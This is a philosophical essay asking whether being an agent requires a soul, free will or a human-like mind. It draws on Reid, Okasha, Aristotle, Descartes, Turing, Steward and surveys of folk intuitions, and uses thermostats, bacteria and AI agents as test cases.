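# Does Agency Require a Soul or Free Will? Criteria for Agents That Do Not Presuppose Humans

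## What does it mean to call something an agent?

An agent is a system that acts, rather than one that things merely happen to, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers used the word mainly for beings that do things on purpose, with humans as the standard example. Today biologists also apply it to bacteria, economists to anything that chooses consistently, and computer scientists to programs and even thermostats. Some people think this wider use is a mistake because it tacitly credits bacteria, machines or companies with a soul, free will or some other human property.

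What counts as an agent depends on what counts as acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* distinguishes a very broad sense from a narrow one. In the broad sense, anything that causes a change acts, so acid acts on metal and agents are nearly everywhere. In the narrow sense, agency is the capacity to act intentionally. The entry traces the narrow sense to Aristotle and Hume, though analytic philosophers today mostly associate it with influential work by Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). Davidson counts an event as an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Suppose a woman turns on the light and alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. She meant to turn on the light, so alerting the burglar, which is the same event under another description, is also something she did, though she did not mean to do it. If she had instead tripped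 and fallen against the switch, the event would not have been intentional under any description, and on this view she would not have acted.

### The objection

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave the most careful version of the objection in his 1788 essay *Active Power in General*. He observes that every language he knows has active and passive verbs, and that the subject of an active verb names the agent, as in "Raphael drew the cartoons." But people also say that the wind blows and the sea rages. Reid explains that people formed these expressions when they believed the wind and the sea were alive, and kept using them after they lost the belief, much as astronomers still talk of sunrise. He concludes that the universal habit of speaking of the wind as doing things is left over from animism and is no evidence that the wind does anything.

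Reid then asks where we get the idea of acting. He thinks it comes from our own experience of willing a movement and being conscious of producing it. Watching nature cannot give us the idea, because we see changes but never the power that produces them. Reid concludes that being the agent of an effect means being related to it as a person is related to her voluntary actions, which includes conceiving of the action and willing it. He says that anyone who claims a being without thought or will can act "speaks a language that I don't understand", because he thinks the word "agent" has no meaning without conception and will.

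Reid adds that a power to do something includes a power not to do it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Reid* reconstructs the step, a being that can will or refrain from willing must be able to weigh reasons, so an agent needs understanding as well as a will, and its choices must be up to it. Reid allows physicists to say, in what he calls a popular sense, that bodies attract each other, and he points out that Newton expressly warned his readers not to take "attraction" as a claim about physical causes. A present-day follower could likewise say that a biologist who writes that a bacterium seeks oxygen is either speaking loosely or attributing a will to it.

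The extra properties could easily enter the concept of an agent unnoticed. The intentional agents whom philosophers consider are usually also persons or moral agents, and Lilian O'Brien observes in *Intentional agency* that the features that make them so tend to attract attention. People also readily see minds in moving things. The Stanford entry cites a 1944 study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel on how viewers interpret the interactions of animated objects in terms of desires, beliefs and intentions.

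Reid is more cautious than his followers need him to be. He calls his conclusion "most probable", and his comparison with pain exposes a gap in the argument. He says we probably get the idea of pain from our own pains, but the belief that only living beings can feel pain comes from somewhere else, since experience cannot teach us what is necessarily true. The same should hold for acting: even if we each first learn what acting is from our own case, we need a further argument to show that nothing very different from us can act.

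The charge of smuggling can also come from the opposite direction. *Decisions, Decisions*, an essay that argues from a materialist position, makes it against people who attribute control and autonomy to microbes but not to storms. An amoeba and a hurricane both change course in reaction to their environment, and the essay treats the belief that they differ in kind as a milder form of the belief that "we" are separate from our bodies.

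### Three claims that usually travel together

People who object tend to run several things together. *Big Bots Don't Cry* (2025), a post on a blog about computational complexity, is a good recent specimen. Its author grants that memory, perception and reasoning are largely computational, and then supposes that something else, a "soul" for lack of a better name, combines with all that computation to give us self-awareness, agency, free will, emotions and desires. Soul, freedom and a human sort of inner life arrive in one parcel. But there are three claims here:

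- The soul claim: nothing acts unless it has a soul, in the modern sense of a non-physical thing that thinks and moves the body.
- The free-will claim: nothing acts unless it has free will, the control over its choices that people ordinarily take responsibility to require.
- The human-mind claim: nothing acts unless it has mental capacities of a human kind. Candidates vary. Reid asks for will and understanding, Davidson for language, and *Beyond Personhood* (2024), which draws on the Aristotelian tradition, for intrinsic desires and motivations that shape the agent's selfhood.

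One can hold any of these claims and reject the other two. Davidson came close to holding only the human-mind claim. He thought that only creatures with a language have beliefs and desires, so only humans act in his sense. But he appeals to ordinary mental states and events as the causes of action, not to a soul. Alfred Mele, defending this kind of theory, has argued that an account of intentional action is not meant to be an account of free action.

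Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, breaks free will down into intentional agency, alternative possibilities to choose from, and control over the resulting action. He argues that a computer could in principle have all three without any mysterious ingredient. List does not himself claim that agency requires free will, since he treats agency as one component of free will, which a system might have without the others. But someone could accept his analysis and add that anything without alternatives does not really act. That person would require every agent to have free will, but not a soul or a specifically human mind. Holding only the soul claim is odder but still coherent. Someone could believe that an immaterial soul moves every worm by fixed laws that leave no room for choice, and that the soul's thinking amounts to a dim sense of warmth and damp.

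A person can also reject any one of these claims while accepting the others. A materialist can agree with Reid that agents need both freedom and human understanding, and say that brains supply both. A believer in souls may think that every soul's choices follow inevitably from earlier ones, and that this rules out free will, but still hold that human souls act. Someone who thinks agents need free, immaterial souls may grant such souls to dogs, which do not talk or plan for next year. An argument against one claim therefore does not refute the others. For example, if brains contain no soul, it does not follow that thermostats act.

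The claim that agency requires free will, at least, does not seem true by definition. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI and the social contract, asks how agents differ from non-agents and how free agents differ from unfree ones. The second question would be pointless if "unfree agent" were a contradiction.

Naturalists also disagree among themselves about what counts as an agent. A naturalistic account uses only entities and processes that the sciences can study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a minimal form of naturalism as widely endorsed among philosophers of action. This form avoids any appeal to irreducible purposes or to causation by a substance rather than by events. Davidson's theory is naturalistic in this sense, but it does not count the bacterium as an agent.

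A different complaint is that a test for agency is anthropocentric, meaning that its wording allows only humans, or things resembling humans, to pass. "Deliberates the way a person does" is such a test. "Has a language" is a less clear case. Perhaps only humans passed it when Davidson was writing in 1982, but its wording doesn't mention humans, and a machine could in principle pass it. A test is not anthropocentric merely because few things pass it.

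### Four senses of "agent"

People disagree about what counts as an agent partly because they use the word in different senses. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes four senses.

The minimal agent is the weakest. It does something, where the immediate cause of what it does lies inside it. Okasha borrows an example from Fred Dretske: a captive rat moves its paw towards a lever to get food, and then a scientist takes hold of the paw and moves it. The rat does the one and undergoes the other. By this standard cells, hearts and many machines are agents, since cells divide and hearts beat from causes within them. A species is not one. We say that a species "goes" extinct, but extinction is what happens to it when its members die. (Some theorists use "minimal agency" for something stronger, which includes a goal and a metabolism that keeps the system in being. Here the phrase has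 only Okasha's meaning.)

In artificial intelligence, an intelligent agent is something that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. A thermostat qualifies because it registers the temperature and switches the heating on below a set point. Computer scientists call it a reflex agent because its behaviour depends only on its present input. More complex intelligent agents learn, plan ahead or pursue goals. A goal here is an end that a system's behaviour tends to reach from different starting points and despite disturbances, whether or not anything inside the system represents that end.

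The idea of a rational agent comes from economics, where "rational" means consistent in one's choices. Suppose a pigeon picks food *a* over food *b*, and *b* over *c*. Its choices are transitive if it also picks *a* over *c*. If the pigeon can rank every pair in a finite set of options, and the rankings are transitive, then we can give each option *x* a number *u(x)* such that *u(x)* is greater than *u(y)* exactly when the pigeon prefers *x* to *y*. The pigeon then behaves as if it were maximising *u*, whatever goes on in its head. Okasha notes that researchers have tested rats, pigeons and even insects for this kind of consistency.

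The last kind is the philosophers' intentional agent, whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour in a suitable way. A woman who opens a window because she wants air and believes this will let some in is an intentional agent. On Okasha's view, a bacterium swimming towards oxygen is not, because the right explanation of its movement involves no psychology.

These senses cannot be ranked neatly from weakest to strongest. A person who prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* fails the economist's test but still acts on beliefs and desires. But the list does show where Reid's argument has force. It is a serious objection to calling a bacterium an intentional agent, but it works against calling one an agent in the minimal sense only if that sense marks no real difference. The example of the rat's paw suggests that it does mark one.

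Reid and Okasha disagree about the heart. Reid holds that our hearts do not beat by our power, because their beating is not subject to our will, so he infers that some other agent must be responsible. In Okasha's minimal sense of agency, we can say that the heart itself does the beating, without referring to the will.

Some who accept several senses of "agent" don't give them equal weight. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) allows that different fields may need different concepts of agency and that no single one is correct. But it focuses on agents that deliberate, and says that attempts to explain what makes a thermostat or a cell "agent-like" use the word in a broad and metaphorical sense.

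### Consciousness and moral standing

People often associate several other properties with the word "agent". One is consciousness, or having experiences. *Free Agency, Personhood, and Moral Worth*, a set of personal notes, uses the beehive to distinguish consciousness from decision-making. Scouts report on possible nest sites and the hive converges on one, yet there is much less reason to think that the hive has experiences than that a single bee does. That last judgement is an intuition, as nobody has a test for experience in hives. Still, none of Okasha's first three senses mentions experience, and the intentional sense requires it only if beliefs and desires do.

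A moral agent is a being that others can hold answerable for what it does. Reid argues in *The Liberty of Moral Agents* that a moral agent needs some practical judgement as well as a will, because a being that cannot judge one choice better than another can choose neither rightly nor wrongly. A two-year-old who hits her brother has acted, and may well have wanted to, but few people would hold her answerable as they would an adult. She is still a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake.

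Whether agency confers moral standing is disputed. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) holds that we can regard a robot as an agent without regarding it as human, and that agency requires no emotions or feelings. The paper adds that we would owe such machines the obligations we owe to any agent. Its examples are autonomous robots that people deal with as agents. The same inference would be hard to take seriously for a thermostat, so it matters which sense of "agent" a moral argument relies on.

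### Nine cases and three criteria

A few cases cover most of the disagreement about what counts as an agent. A rock is about as passive as anything can be. A gas is in constant motion, but List uses air molecules floating about in a thermodynamic system to illustrate what humans would be if they made no choices. A hurricane holds its shape for days, draws energy from warm water and changes course. A thermostat keeps a room near a temperature that someone else set. A bacterium swims towards oxygen and keeps itself alive in the process. A chess program only selects moves, though often better ones than its programmers could find.

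Nearly everyone accepts that human beings are agents. A company signs contracts and goes to court, though people carry out these acts on its behalf, and philosophers disagree about whether a group's agency is anything more than the agency of its members. An AI agent built on a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue it) takes an instruction, runs other software, and uses the results to choose its next step.

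Okasha's four senses of agency settle some of these cases quickly. The rock is not an agent in any of them, and the human being is an agent in most. The hurricane is harder to classify. Much of what it does has its immediate cause in the air circulating inside it, so it may well be an agent in the minimal sense. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a further condition, but it should not be having a mind like ours, because that would settle the question in the objector's favor by definition.

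Three informally proposed conditions for agency make no mention of humans, and each has its own literature. The first is the size of a system's internal state, meaning how many configurations its internal variables, including memory, can take. *Decisions, Decisions* suggests something similar, telling readers who wonder how life differs from rocks to check the complexity of internal structure. The second is low entropy relative to the surroundings, where entropy measures how many states a system may be in given a coarse description of it. *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* criticizes familiar models of agents for leaving out both entropy and energy. The third is selectivity, or how few of the available actions a system takes, or how few of the possible outcomes it produces. For example, a chess program plays one of the thirty or so moves that the rules allow.

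## Does an agent need a soul?

Aristotle and Descartes meant different things by "soul". Aristotle thought a soul is what makes any living body alive, so even an oak tree has one. Descartes thought it is a thinking thing distinct from the body, and that among earthly creatures only humans have one. People who suspect that calling something an agent tacitly assumes it has a soul usually have something like Descartes's definition in mind.

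### Aristotle's soul

In *De Anima (On the Soul)*, Aristotle defines the soul, or *psyche*, as the "first actuality" of a natural body that has organs. He explains the term by distinguishing having knowledge from using it. A geometer still knows geometry while asleep, and she uses that knowledge when she wakes and works through a proof. The soul is like the knowledge she has while asleep, in that it is a set of capacities a living body keeps even when it isn't exercising them.

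*De Anima* (2021), a set of course notes from Boise State University, explains that Aristotle thought a body must be natural and have organs to have a soul. In his physics, fire is natural because it rises by its own nature, but it has no organs, meaning parts with a specific function. An axe has parts with functions, but they come from its maker, so neither fire nor an axe has a soul. A plant has a soul because it grows by its own nature and its parts have functions. For example, Aristotle says the leaf shelters the pericarp and the pericarp shelters the fruit.

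Souls differ in their powers. A plant has only the nutritive power, which lets it feed, grow and reproduce. Animals can also perceive, and many of them can move about. Humans can reason as well. The later powers depend on the earlier ones, so nothing can perceive unless it can also feed. The general definition of the soul applies to plants, animals and humans alike, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Psychology* stresses.

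A soul in this sense is not an extra part. Aristotle says we need not ask whether soul and body are one, any more than we ask it about wax and its shape. The shape is distinct from the wax, since the wax could take another shape, but nobody wonders how the two stay together. Menn, in *Aristotle’s Definition of Soul and the Programme of the De Anima*, describes this as a middle way between materialism and dualism, the view that mind and body are two different kinds of thing. The intellect may be an exception. Aristotle thought it might be separable from the body, because thinking seemed to him to have no organ, and scholars still argue about what he meant.

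If agents need a soul of this kind, they must be alive. A bacterium meets this requirement, but a thermostat and a chess program do not. For Aristotle, a soul is at most necessary for agency in the full sense, since he denies in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that beasts, which have souls, share in action.

If a soul matters because of how it organises a body, an agent may not even need to be alive. In *Agents*, the computer scientist John Sowa treats an agent's psyche as its functional organisation and looks for counterparts of Aristotle's powers in machines. He suggests, as metaphors, that a robot feeds by recharging its batteries and a program by obtaining computer time and storage from its host, which makes a computer virus a parasite. Even if these are only metaphors, someone who denies that the robot is an agent has to say what its organisation lacks. Answering "a soul" in Aristotle's sense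 doesn't help, because that refers to the organisation itself.

### Descartes's soul

Descartes split Aristotle's concept of the soul in two. Replying to a critic of his *Meditations* (1641), he wrote that the principle by which we are nourished differs in kind from the principle by which we think. He thought "soul" was ambiguous if it covered both, so he preferred to speak of the mind. He explained feeding, growth and the heartbeat as mechanical workings of the body.

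That left nothing for an animal's soul to do. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes says we could not tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey from a real monkey. He thought two tests would always distinguish a machine from a human being. The machine could not arrange words to answer whatever people said in its presence. And although it might do some things better than we do, it would fail at others, which would reveal that it moved by the arrangement of its parts and lacked understanding. He thought animals fail both tests and are therefore machines. He did not deny that they are alive, or that they have sensation so far as it depends on bodily organs.

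Both tests concern behaviour, so Descartes infers a soul from what a body can do. Language models now produce apt replies on almost any subject, so anyone who relies on the first test must either accept that they have souls or look for a different test.

### How would a soul move a body?

Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia put the best-known objection to Descartes in a letter of May 1643. She asked how the soul, if it only thinks, can make the body perform voluntary actions. As she understood motion, one thing moves another by pushing it, and the resulting motion depends on the push and on the pushing object's surface. Pushing requires contact, and having a surface requires taking up space. Descartes had said that the soul takes up no space, and she could not see how an immaterial thing could touch anything.

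Descartes replied that Elisabeth was using the wrong model. He said that we understand the union of soul and body through a basic notion of its own, and should not try to explain it by the way bodies push each other. He compared the soul to heaviness, which people had imagined as a quality that moves a stone downwards without touching its surface. Elisabeth answered that she would find it easier to accept that the soul is material than that an immaterial thing can move a body.

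Her objection depends on a theory of motion that physicists later abandoned. Newton's gravity involves no contact. David Hume also argued that we never perceive how any cause produces its effect, even when one billiard ball strikes another. So a dualist can say that the soul's power over the body is no more mysterious than other basic powers.

Jaegwon Kim gave a version of the objection that does not assume causes work by pushing. Suppose two people fire rifles at the same moment and two men die. We can tell which shot killed which man from where the rifles were and where they pointed. Now suppose two souls make the same decision at the same moment and one arm goes up. If souls have no location in space, what makes it true that the first soul raised the arm? A dualist may answer that each soul has power over one body. That is consistent, but it leaves the pairing of souls with bodies as a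 brute fact.

The other main objection relies on the causal closure of physics, a principle many philosophers accept, which holds that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If the movement of an arm has a sufficient physical cause, a non-physical soul could only be a second, superfluous cause. It would be strange if every voluntary movement had two causes, so the soul does not move the arm.

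The conservation of energy does not by itself establish closure, though people sometimes cite it. Energy stays constant in a system that nothing outside affects, and a dualist thinks that something outside the physical world does affect the brain. David Papineau points to better evidence. He argues that scientists came to accept closure only in the twentieth century, after physiologists had studied nerves and cells in great detail without finding any forces peculiar to life or mind. This evidence is strong but inductive, since nobody has traced every physical event in a brain during a decision.

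Richard Swinburne, who defends souls in *Mind, Brain, and Free Will* (2013), argues that nobody could be justified in believing that our intentions have no effect on our bodies. Suppose a neuroscientist wants to show that intentions never cause movements. She needs to know when her subjects formed their intentions, so she relies on what they tell her. But she has good reason to trust their reports only if she thinks their experiences caused those reports. Her evidence would therefore undermine her conclusion. Swinburne also thinks that our inability to explain how mind and brain affect each other is no reason to deny that they do.

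Swinburne's argument works well against people who think the mind is a mere by-product of the brain. It is weaker against materialists who think intentions *are* brain events, since they agree that intentions cause movements and see no conflict with closure. Swinburne therefore needs a separate argument that intentions are not physical. He says a person can know her own intentions in a way that nobody else could, whereas anyone could in principle observe her brain. Materialists usually reply that one event can be known in two ways.

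Even if Swinburne is right that humans have souls, it does not follow that every agent needs one. He attributes souls to humans and the higher animals because he thinks they are conscious and that only a soul can be the subject of consciousness. This argument would show that a bacterium or a company needs a soul to act only if agents must be conscious, which is a further claim.

### What makes the soul an agent?

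Even if souls can affect bodies, requiring every agent to have one leads to a regress. Suppose a woman opens a window, and someone says this was an action because her soul weighed the reasons and decided to open it. Weighing reasons and deciding are things an agent does, so her soul is an agent too. If every agent must have a soul, her soul must have one as well, and so on without end.

Gilbert Ryle raised a similar problem in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) about the acts of will that supposedly make our movements voluntary. If an act of will is itself voluntary, another act of will has to come before it. If it isn't, why should the movement it causes count as voluntary?

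The dualist can easily stop the regress by saying that whatever acts must either have a soul or be one. The woman acts because she has a soul, and the soul acts by its own nature. Many who say this add that the soul is what philosophers call an agent cause. The reply is logically acceptable, since every explanation has to stop somewhere.

But this is a bigger concession than it seems, because it means that something can act without having a soul inside it, provided it is the right sort of thing. The natural answer is that the right sort of thing responds to reasons, settles on one option and brings about a movement. We can describe these abilities without saying that whatever has them is immaterial. A dualist may believe that only an immaterial thing could have them, but she then has to show what immateriality contributes, and replacing the woman with a soul that does the same deciding does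 not show this.

Aristotle thinks it is better to say that the human being pities, learns or thinks with the soul than that the soul does these things. On his view, the woman opens the window, and her soul consists partly of the capacities that enable her to do it. This avoids the problem of having to explain the agency of a second agent inside her.

### Could a machine have a soul?

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing considered the "theological objection" to machine thought. The objection is that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, so no animal or machine can think. Turing accepted no part of this argument but answered it in theological terms.

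Turing replied that the objection limits God's power. He argued that God could give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, though we might expect Him to do so only if a mutation had also given the elephant a brain good enough to serve the soul's needs. Turing thought the same could be said of a machine. People who built such machines would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates," as parents do, and would not be usurping His power to create souls. Turing added that theological arguments did not much impress him, and recalled that people had once quoted scripture against Copernicus.

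Someone could accept all of Turing's reply and still hold that nothing thinks, or acts, without a soul. But she could no longer rule out a machine merely because it is a machine. Since we have no way to look for souls directly, she would have to judge the machine by its organisation and behaviour, as Turing's God does with the elephant's brain.

In October 2025, Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that a "soul" gives us agency and free will when it combines with the brain's computing power. Computations are mathematical objects, he says, and we cannot reason from a mathematical object to its existence in the physical world. But Descartes could reason that he himself existed, so Fortnow concludes that there must be more to us than computation.

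The weak step in Fortnow's argument is his claim that even the execution of a computation is mathematical. A materialist will deny this, because a computer running an algorithm is a physical thing that uses electricity and gets warm, even if the algorithm itself is an abstract object. At most, the argument shows that a person is not an abstract algorithm.

Fortnow admits that he can't explain how the soul interacts with the brain or prove that he has one. His reason for believing that other people have souls is that we would not otherwise have concepts such as self-awareness. He also believes that AI models have no souls and never will, although they use the word "self-awareness" fluently. He could say that they picked up the concept from us, and that may well be right. But then using the concept isn't enough to show that the user has a soul, and he needs some other reason to think that other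 people do.

Fortnow's best example is a crying baby. A religion professor who had sat next to a baby on a plane told him that babies sometimes cry just because they need a parent to hold them. Fortnow can imagine a computer doing the equivalent of crying but not having the need. Many people will share that intuition, but it concerns needs and feelings, which a materialist can attribute to the kind of animal a baby is.

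### Vitalism

According to a standard definition quoted in *Empirical vitalism* (Hueck, 2025), vitalists make the broader claim that organisms differ fundamentally from non-living things because they contain some non-physical element or because different principles govern them. A vitalist can therefore attribute something soul-like to a bacterium without supposing that it thinks. When biologists call bacteria agents, critics sometimes accuse them of reviving vitalism.

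In 1891 the embryologist Hans Driesch shook apart two-celled sea urchin embryos and found that each cell could grow into a complete, though smaller, larva. He came to think that no machine could do this, since half a machine does not rebuild the whole, and concluded that a non-physical factor directs development. He called this factor *entelechy*, after Aristotle's word for actuality, though Aristotle had used the word to describe how a body is organised, not something that does the organising. Driesch underestimated what physical mechanisms can do. Biologists now explain his result without any such factor, because each of the two cells carries a full set of genes and cells adjust their development in response to signals from their neighbours.

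Hueck accepts that vitalism in general faces the problem that nobody can observe the non-physical element, but he thinks we can overcome this by observing organisms differently. He starts from Kant, who argued that to recognise something as an organism, we have to think of its parts as serving the whole and of the whole as producing itself. Kant did not think we could explain these features by mechanical causes, but he also denied that experience could prove that nature contains real purposes.

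Hueck's example is six drawings of a nipplewort leaf as it grows. We see six separate shapes. To see them as one leaf developing, we have to imagine the changes between them, such as the blade widening and rounding and the stalk lengthening. This takes an effort of will, but the leaf determines each step. Hueck concludes that the force we experience while doing this is "at least similar to" the force at work in the leaf.

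Hueck is probably right that following a leaf's growth closely takes active imagination, but it doesn't follow that the leaf contains a force resembling the observer's will. Someone could study six photographs of a sand dune moving across a beach and imagine the changes between them with equal care. Her imagination would be just as active, and the dune would constrain it just as firmly, but she would have no reason to think the dune contained such a force. Hueck quotes Kant's warning against "mental jugglery", by which Kant meant reading purposes into things. Hueck replies that patient observation follows the organism without imposing anything on it, but the dune observer could say the same about her own observation.

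### Do ordinary people think choice requires a soul?

If people meant that a soul was involved when they spoke of choosing or acting freely, calling something a free agent would imply that it has a soul. Psychologists have tested whether people do mean this, mostly by asking them about free will.

Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle published two experiments in 2014. In the first, as Brown University (2014) described it, 197 online volunteers each read about one of five characters:

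- a normal human;
- a human who could not use his thoughts to control his actions;
- a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body;
- an artificial intelligence in a human body;
- an advanced robot.

The character broke seven rules of varying seriousness. Participants rated how much blame it deserved for each, then said whether it could choose, form intentions and so on, and whether it had a soul. They generally thought both humans had souls but only the normal one had free will. They overwhelmingly thought the cyborg had free will, and generally thought it had no soul. They blamed the normal human and the cyborg the most.

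The second experiment, with 124 new participants, used four characters, one for each combination of having or lacking a soul and having or lacking choice. *Free will without metaphysics*, Monroe's own summary in In-Mind, reports that participants' views about whether a character could choose accounted for 41% of the variation in their judgements of free will and 52% of the variation in blame. Their views about whether it had a soul, or was an uncaused cause, accounted for 7% and 0% respectively. Of the participants, 68% said they believed in souls, so the result was not due to all of them being materialists.

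*Ordinary people think free will is a lack of constraint* (Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele, 2018) includes a story in which scientists discover that nobody has a soul. John sees a twenty-dollar bill fall from a stranger's pocket and keeps it. Mele reports in The Philosophers' Magazine that 90% of participants agreed that John had free will and 4% disagreed. When John instead picked the stranger's pocket, 87% agreed and 10% disagreed.

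A minority of participants did think that lacking a soul reduces free will. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025), a review of 36 studies, reports that beliefs about conscious decision-making mediated 83% of the effect of having a soul, with no significant direct effect. These participants seem to have thought that John needs a soul to have free will because he needs one to make decisions, which is close to the claim that agency requires a soul.

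Other results point the opposite way. Wisniewski, Deutschländer and Haynes (2019), in *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs*, surveyed 900 people in the United States and 900 in Singapore. The samples matched the population by sex and came close by age. About 77% of the Americans and 83% of the Singaporeans agreed that people would have no free will if they turned out to have no immaterial souls. People who believed more strongly in a non-physical mind also believed more strongly in free will, and Forstmann and Burgmer (2018), in *A free will needs a free mind*, found the same connection.

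Some 80% of participants say that people without souls would lack free will, yet 90% grant it to soulless John. The samples differed, but the difference in questions probably matters more. Wisniewski and colleagues asked about a general principle, while the story describes a particular man who notices some money and takes it, which makes it hard not to think of him as choosing. Both methods have weaknesses. A participant who firmly believes in souls may ignore the instruction to imagine that John lacks one. And agreement with general principles is a poor guide to people's concepts if they accept principles that conflict. In Wisniewski and colleagues' survey, at least 86% of those who accepted a definition of free will compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens, also accepted one incompatible with it.

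Evidence also suggests that people answer such questions in ways that protect what they already believe. In *Forget the Folk*, Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019) asked 101 people to assume determinism is true and then say whether people could still have immaterial souls. About 65% leaned towards yes, and those who believed more strongly in souls were more likely to do so.

The data still help show what people mean by "free will." If nearly everyone had denied that John acted freely, it would be hard to maintain that the ordinary concept doesn't require a soul. But many people apply the concept without requiring one, at least in concrete cases and in the United States. Of the 33 studies whose country Lam and Yeung could identify, 29 had participants from the United States. Surveys can't establish whether souls exist or whether something without a soul could choose.

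The experiments also provide little evidence about agency in the minimal sense. Monroe and his colleagues described even the robot as breaking rules, so participants were told that it did something before they were asked about its soul. Participants credited the cyborg with choice but not with a soul, so they treated the two as separate. But the cyborg had a human brain, and someone who thinks that only a human mind can choose would have given the same answers.

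## Does an agent need free will?

Philosophers widely agree that only an agent can have free will, because free will concerns what someone does. They disagree about whether acting requires free will. People assume that it does when they say that calling a bacterium an agent credits it with free will.

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt described an apparent counterexample to the idea that agents need free will. An addict who hates his addiction wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When he does act on it, he deliberately finds the drug, measures it out and injects it. Frankfurt says the addict takes the drug against his will, not of his own free will. But taking it is plainly something he does, unlike shivering in withdrawal. Frankfurt also thought that animals and very young children act on their desires without caring which desires move them, so the question of whether their wills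 are free doesn't arise. If he is right, many agents don't have free will.

### What free will might require

Compatibilists think we could have free will even if determinism is true, meaning that the state of the world at any one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. In a survey that List cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists. G. E. Moore suggested that a person could have acted differently if she would have done so had she chosen to. Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process behind her action responds to reasons.

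Incompatibilists think determinism would rule out free will. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe we have free will and so reject determinism (the term is unrelated to political libertarianism). Sceptics think we have no free will, and some of them think we would lack it even if determinism were false.

Peter van Inwagen set out the best-known case for incompatibilism, the consequence argument, in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Let *P* be a complete description of the world at some moment before people existed, let *L* be the laws of nature, and suppose Ann raises her hand at noon.

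1. If determinism is true, *P* and *L* together entail that Ann raises her hand.
2. So it is a necessary truth that if *P* holds, then *L* leads to Ann's raising her hand.
3. Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth, so nobody has a choice about that one.
4. Nobody has a choice about *P*, which describes a time before anyone existed.
5. If nobody has a choice about one fact, or about whether it leads to another, then nobody has a choice about the other. So nobody has a choice about whether *L* leads to Ann's raising her hand.
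6. Nobody has a choice about *L*.
7. By the same principle, nobody, Ann included, has a choice about her raising her hand.

David Lewis replied in 1981 that Ann could have kept her hand down. If she had, some actual law would have failed to hold shortly beforehand, but she would not have broken it herself or caused the failure. Incompatibilists doubt that she could have an ability she could use only if the past or the laws were different.

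Thomas McKay and David Johnson challenged the principle in step 5 with the example of a coin that somebody could toss but doesn't. Nobody has a choice about whether the coin fails to land heads, since nobody can make it land heads, and the same is true of tails. But the person who could toss it does have a choice about whether it lands neither way. Van Inwagen's principles imply that she doesn't. He accepted the counterexample and revised his definition of having a choice. Incompatibilists still defend versions of the argument.

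Even if the consequence argument is sound, it shows only that Ann had no choice about raising her hand, not that she didn't raise it. To conclude that nobody acts in a deterministic world, we need the further premise that anyone who acts has a choice about what they do.

### Causation by agents

Reid built this premise into his definition of active power, since he held that a power to do something includes a power not to do it. He and his successors also held the agent-causal view, on which the agent herself causes her actions. The usual view is that events cause other events, and that an action is a movement that the agent's beliefs and desires bring about.

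Roderick Chisholm revived the view in *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964). He imagines a man who shoots another. The man isn't responsible if some earlier event beyond his control made him shoot, or if nothing caused the shooting and it just happened. Chisholm concludes that the man caused the shooting and that nothing caused him to do so, which makes each of us a "prime mover unmoved" when we act. But his premises concern responsibility, so they may show only what a man must be like to deserve blame. A spider could still be an agent when it spins a web, even though nobody blames it for anything.

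C. D. Broad had already objected that an event happens at a particular time, whereas the agent exists before and after it. If the man causes the shot at noon, something should explain why he causes it then and not five minutes earlier. An obvious explanation is that he had just seen his enemy, but that is an event. Agent-causalists can say that he uses his power in light of what he sees, but they must then say how seeing his enemy can explain that use without causing it.

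Causation by agents doesn't by itself require an open future. Clarke's *Agency and Incompatibilism* points out that determinism doesn't specify what sort of thing a cause is. Even if the laws of nature and the past settle that Ann will cause her hand to rise at noon, Ann can still be the one who causes it.

### Settling what was not already settled

Helen Steward argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that determinism would rule out agency itself. She thinks that in a deterministic world no person would make a decision, no cow would walk across a field and no spider would spin a web. *AJP Book Note*, a short review of the book, points out that if so, the higher kinds of freedom also conflict with determinism, since anything that has them is an agent.

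Steward holds that whenever agents act, something is up to them, such as whether they scratch their heads now. In her view, something is up to an agent only if the agent settles it by acting, and an agent can settle only what has not already been settled. She concludes that if determinism is true, nobody acts, because the earlier history of the world has already settled everything and left nothing for anyone to settle by acting.

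Clarke offers a precise version of Steward's notion of settling. An action at time *t* settles at *t* whether *p* if and only if the action suffices for *p* or for not-*p*, and nothing before *t* suffices for either. The definition does not refer to responsibility, deliberation or a human mind, so Steward's condition is not anthropocentric. It is the most serious reason for thinking that even a very simple agent needs an open future.

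Clarke accepts that the argument works for settling in this sense but doubts that acting involves settling in this sense. Suppose he reads about the Kennedy assassination and makes up his mind whether Oswald acted alone. He settles what he believes at that moment, because he had not made up his mind before. This could be true even if conditions at the beginning of the world were sufficient for his forming that belief. The past would then have settled the matter in one sense, and he would have settled it later in a different sense. Clarke also mentions a graduate student who asks her adviser how she may arrange her studies. He tells her that it's up to her, and it is implausible that this commits him to indeterminism.

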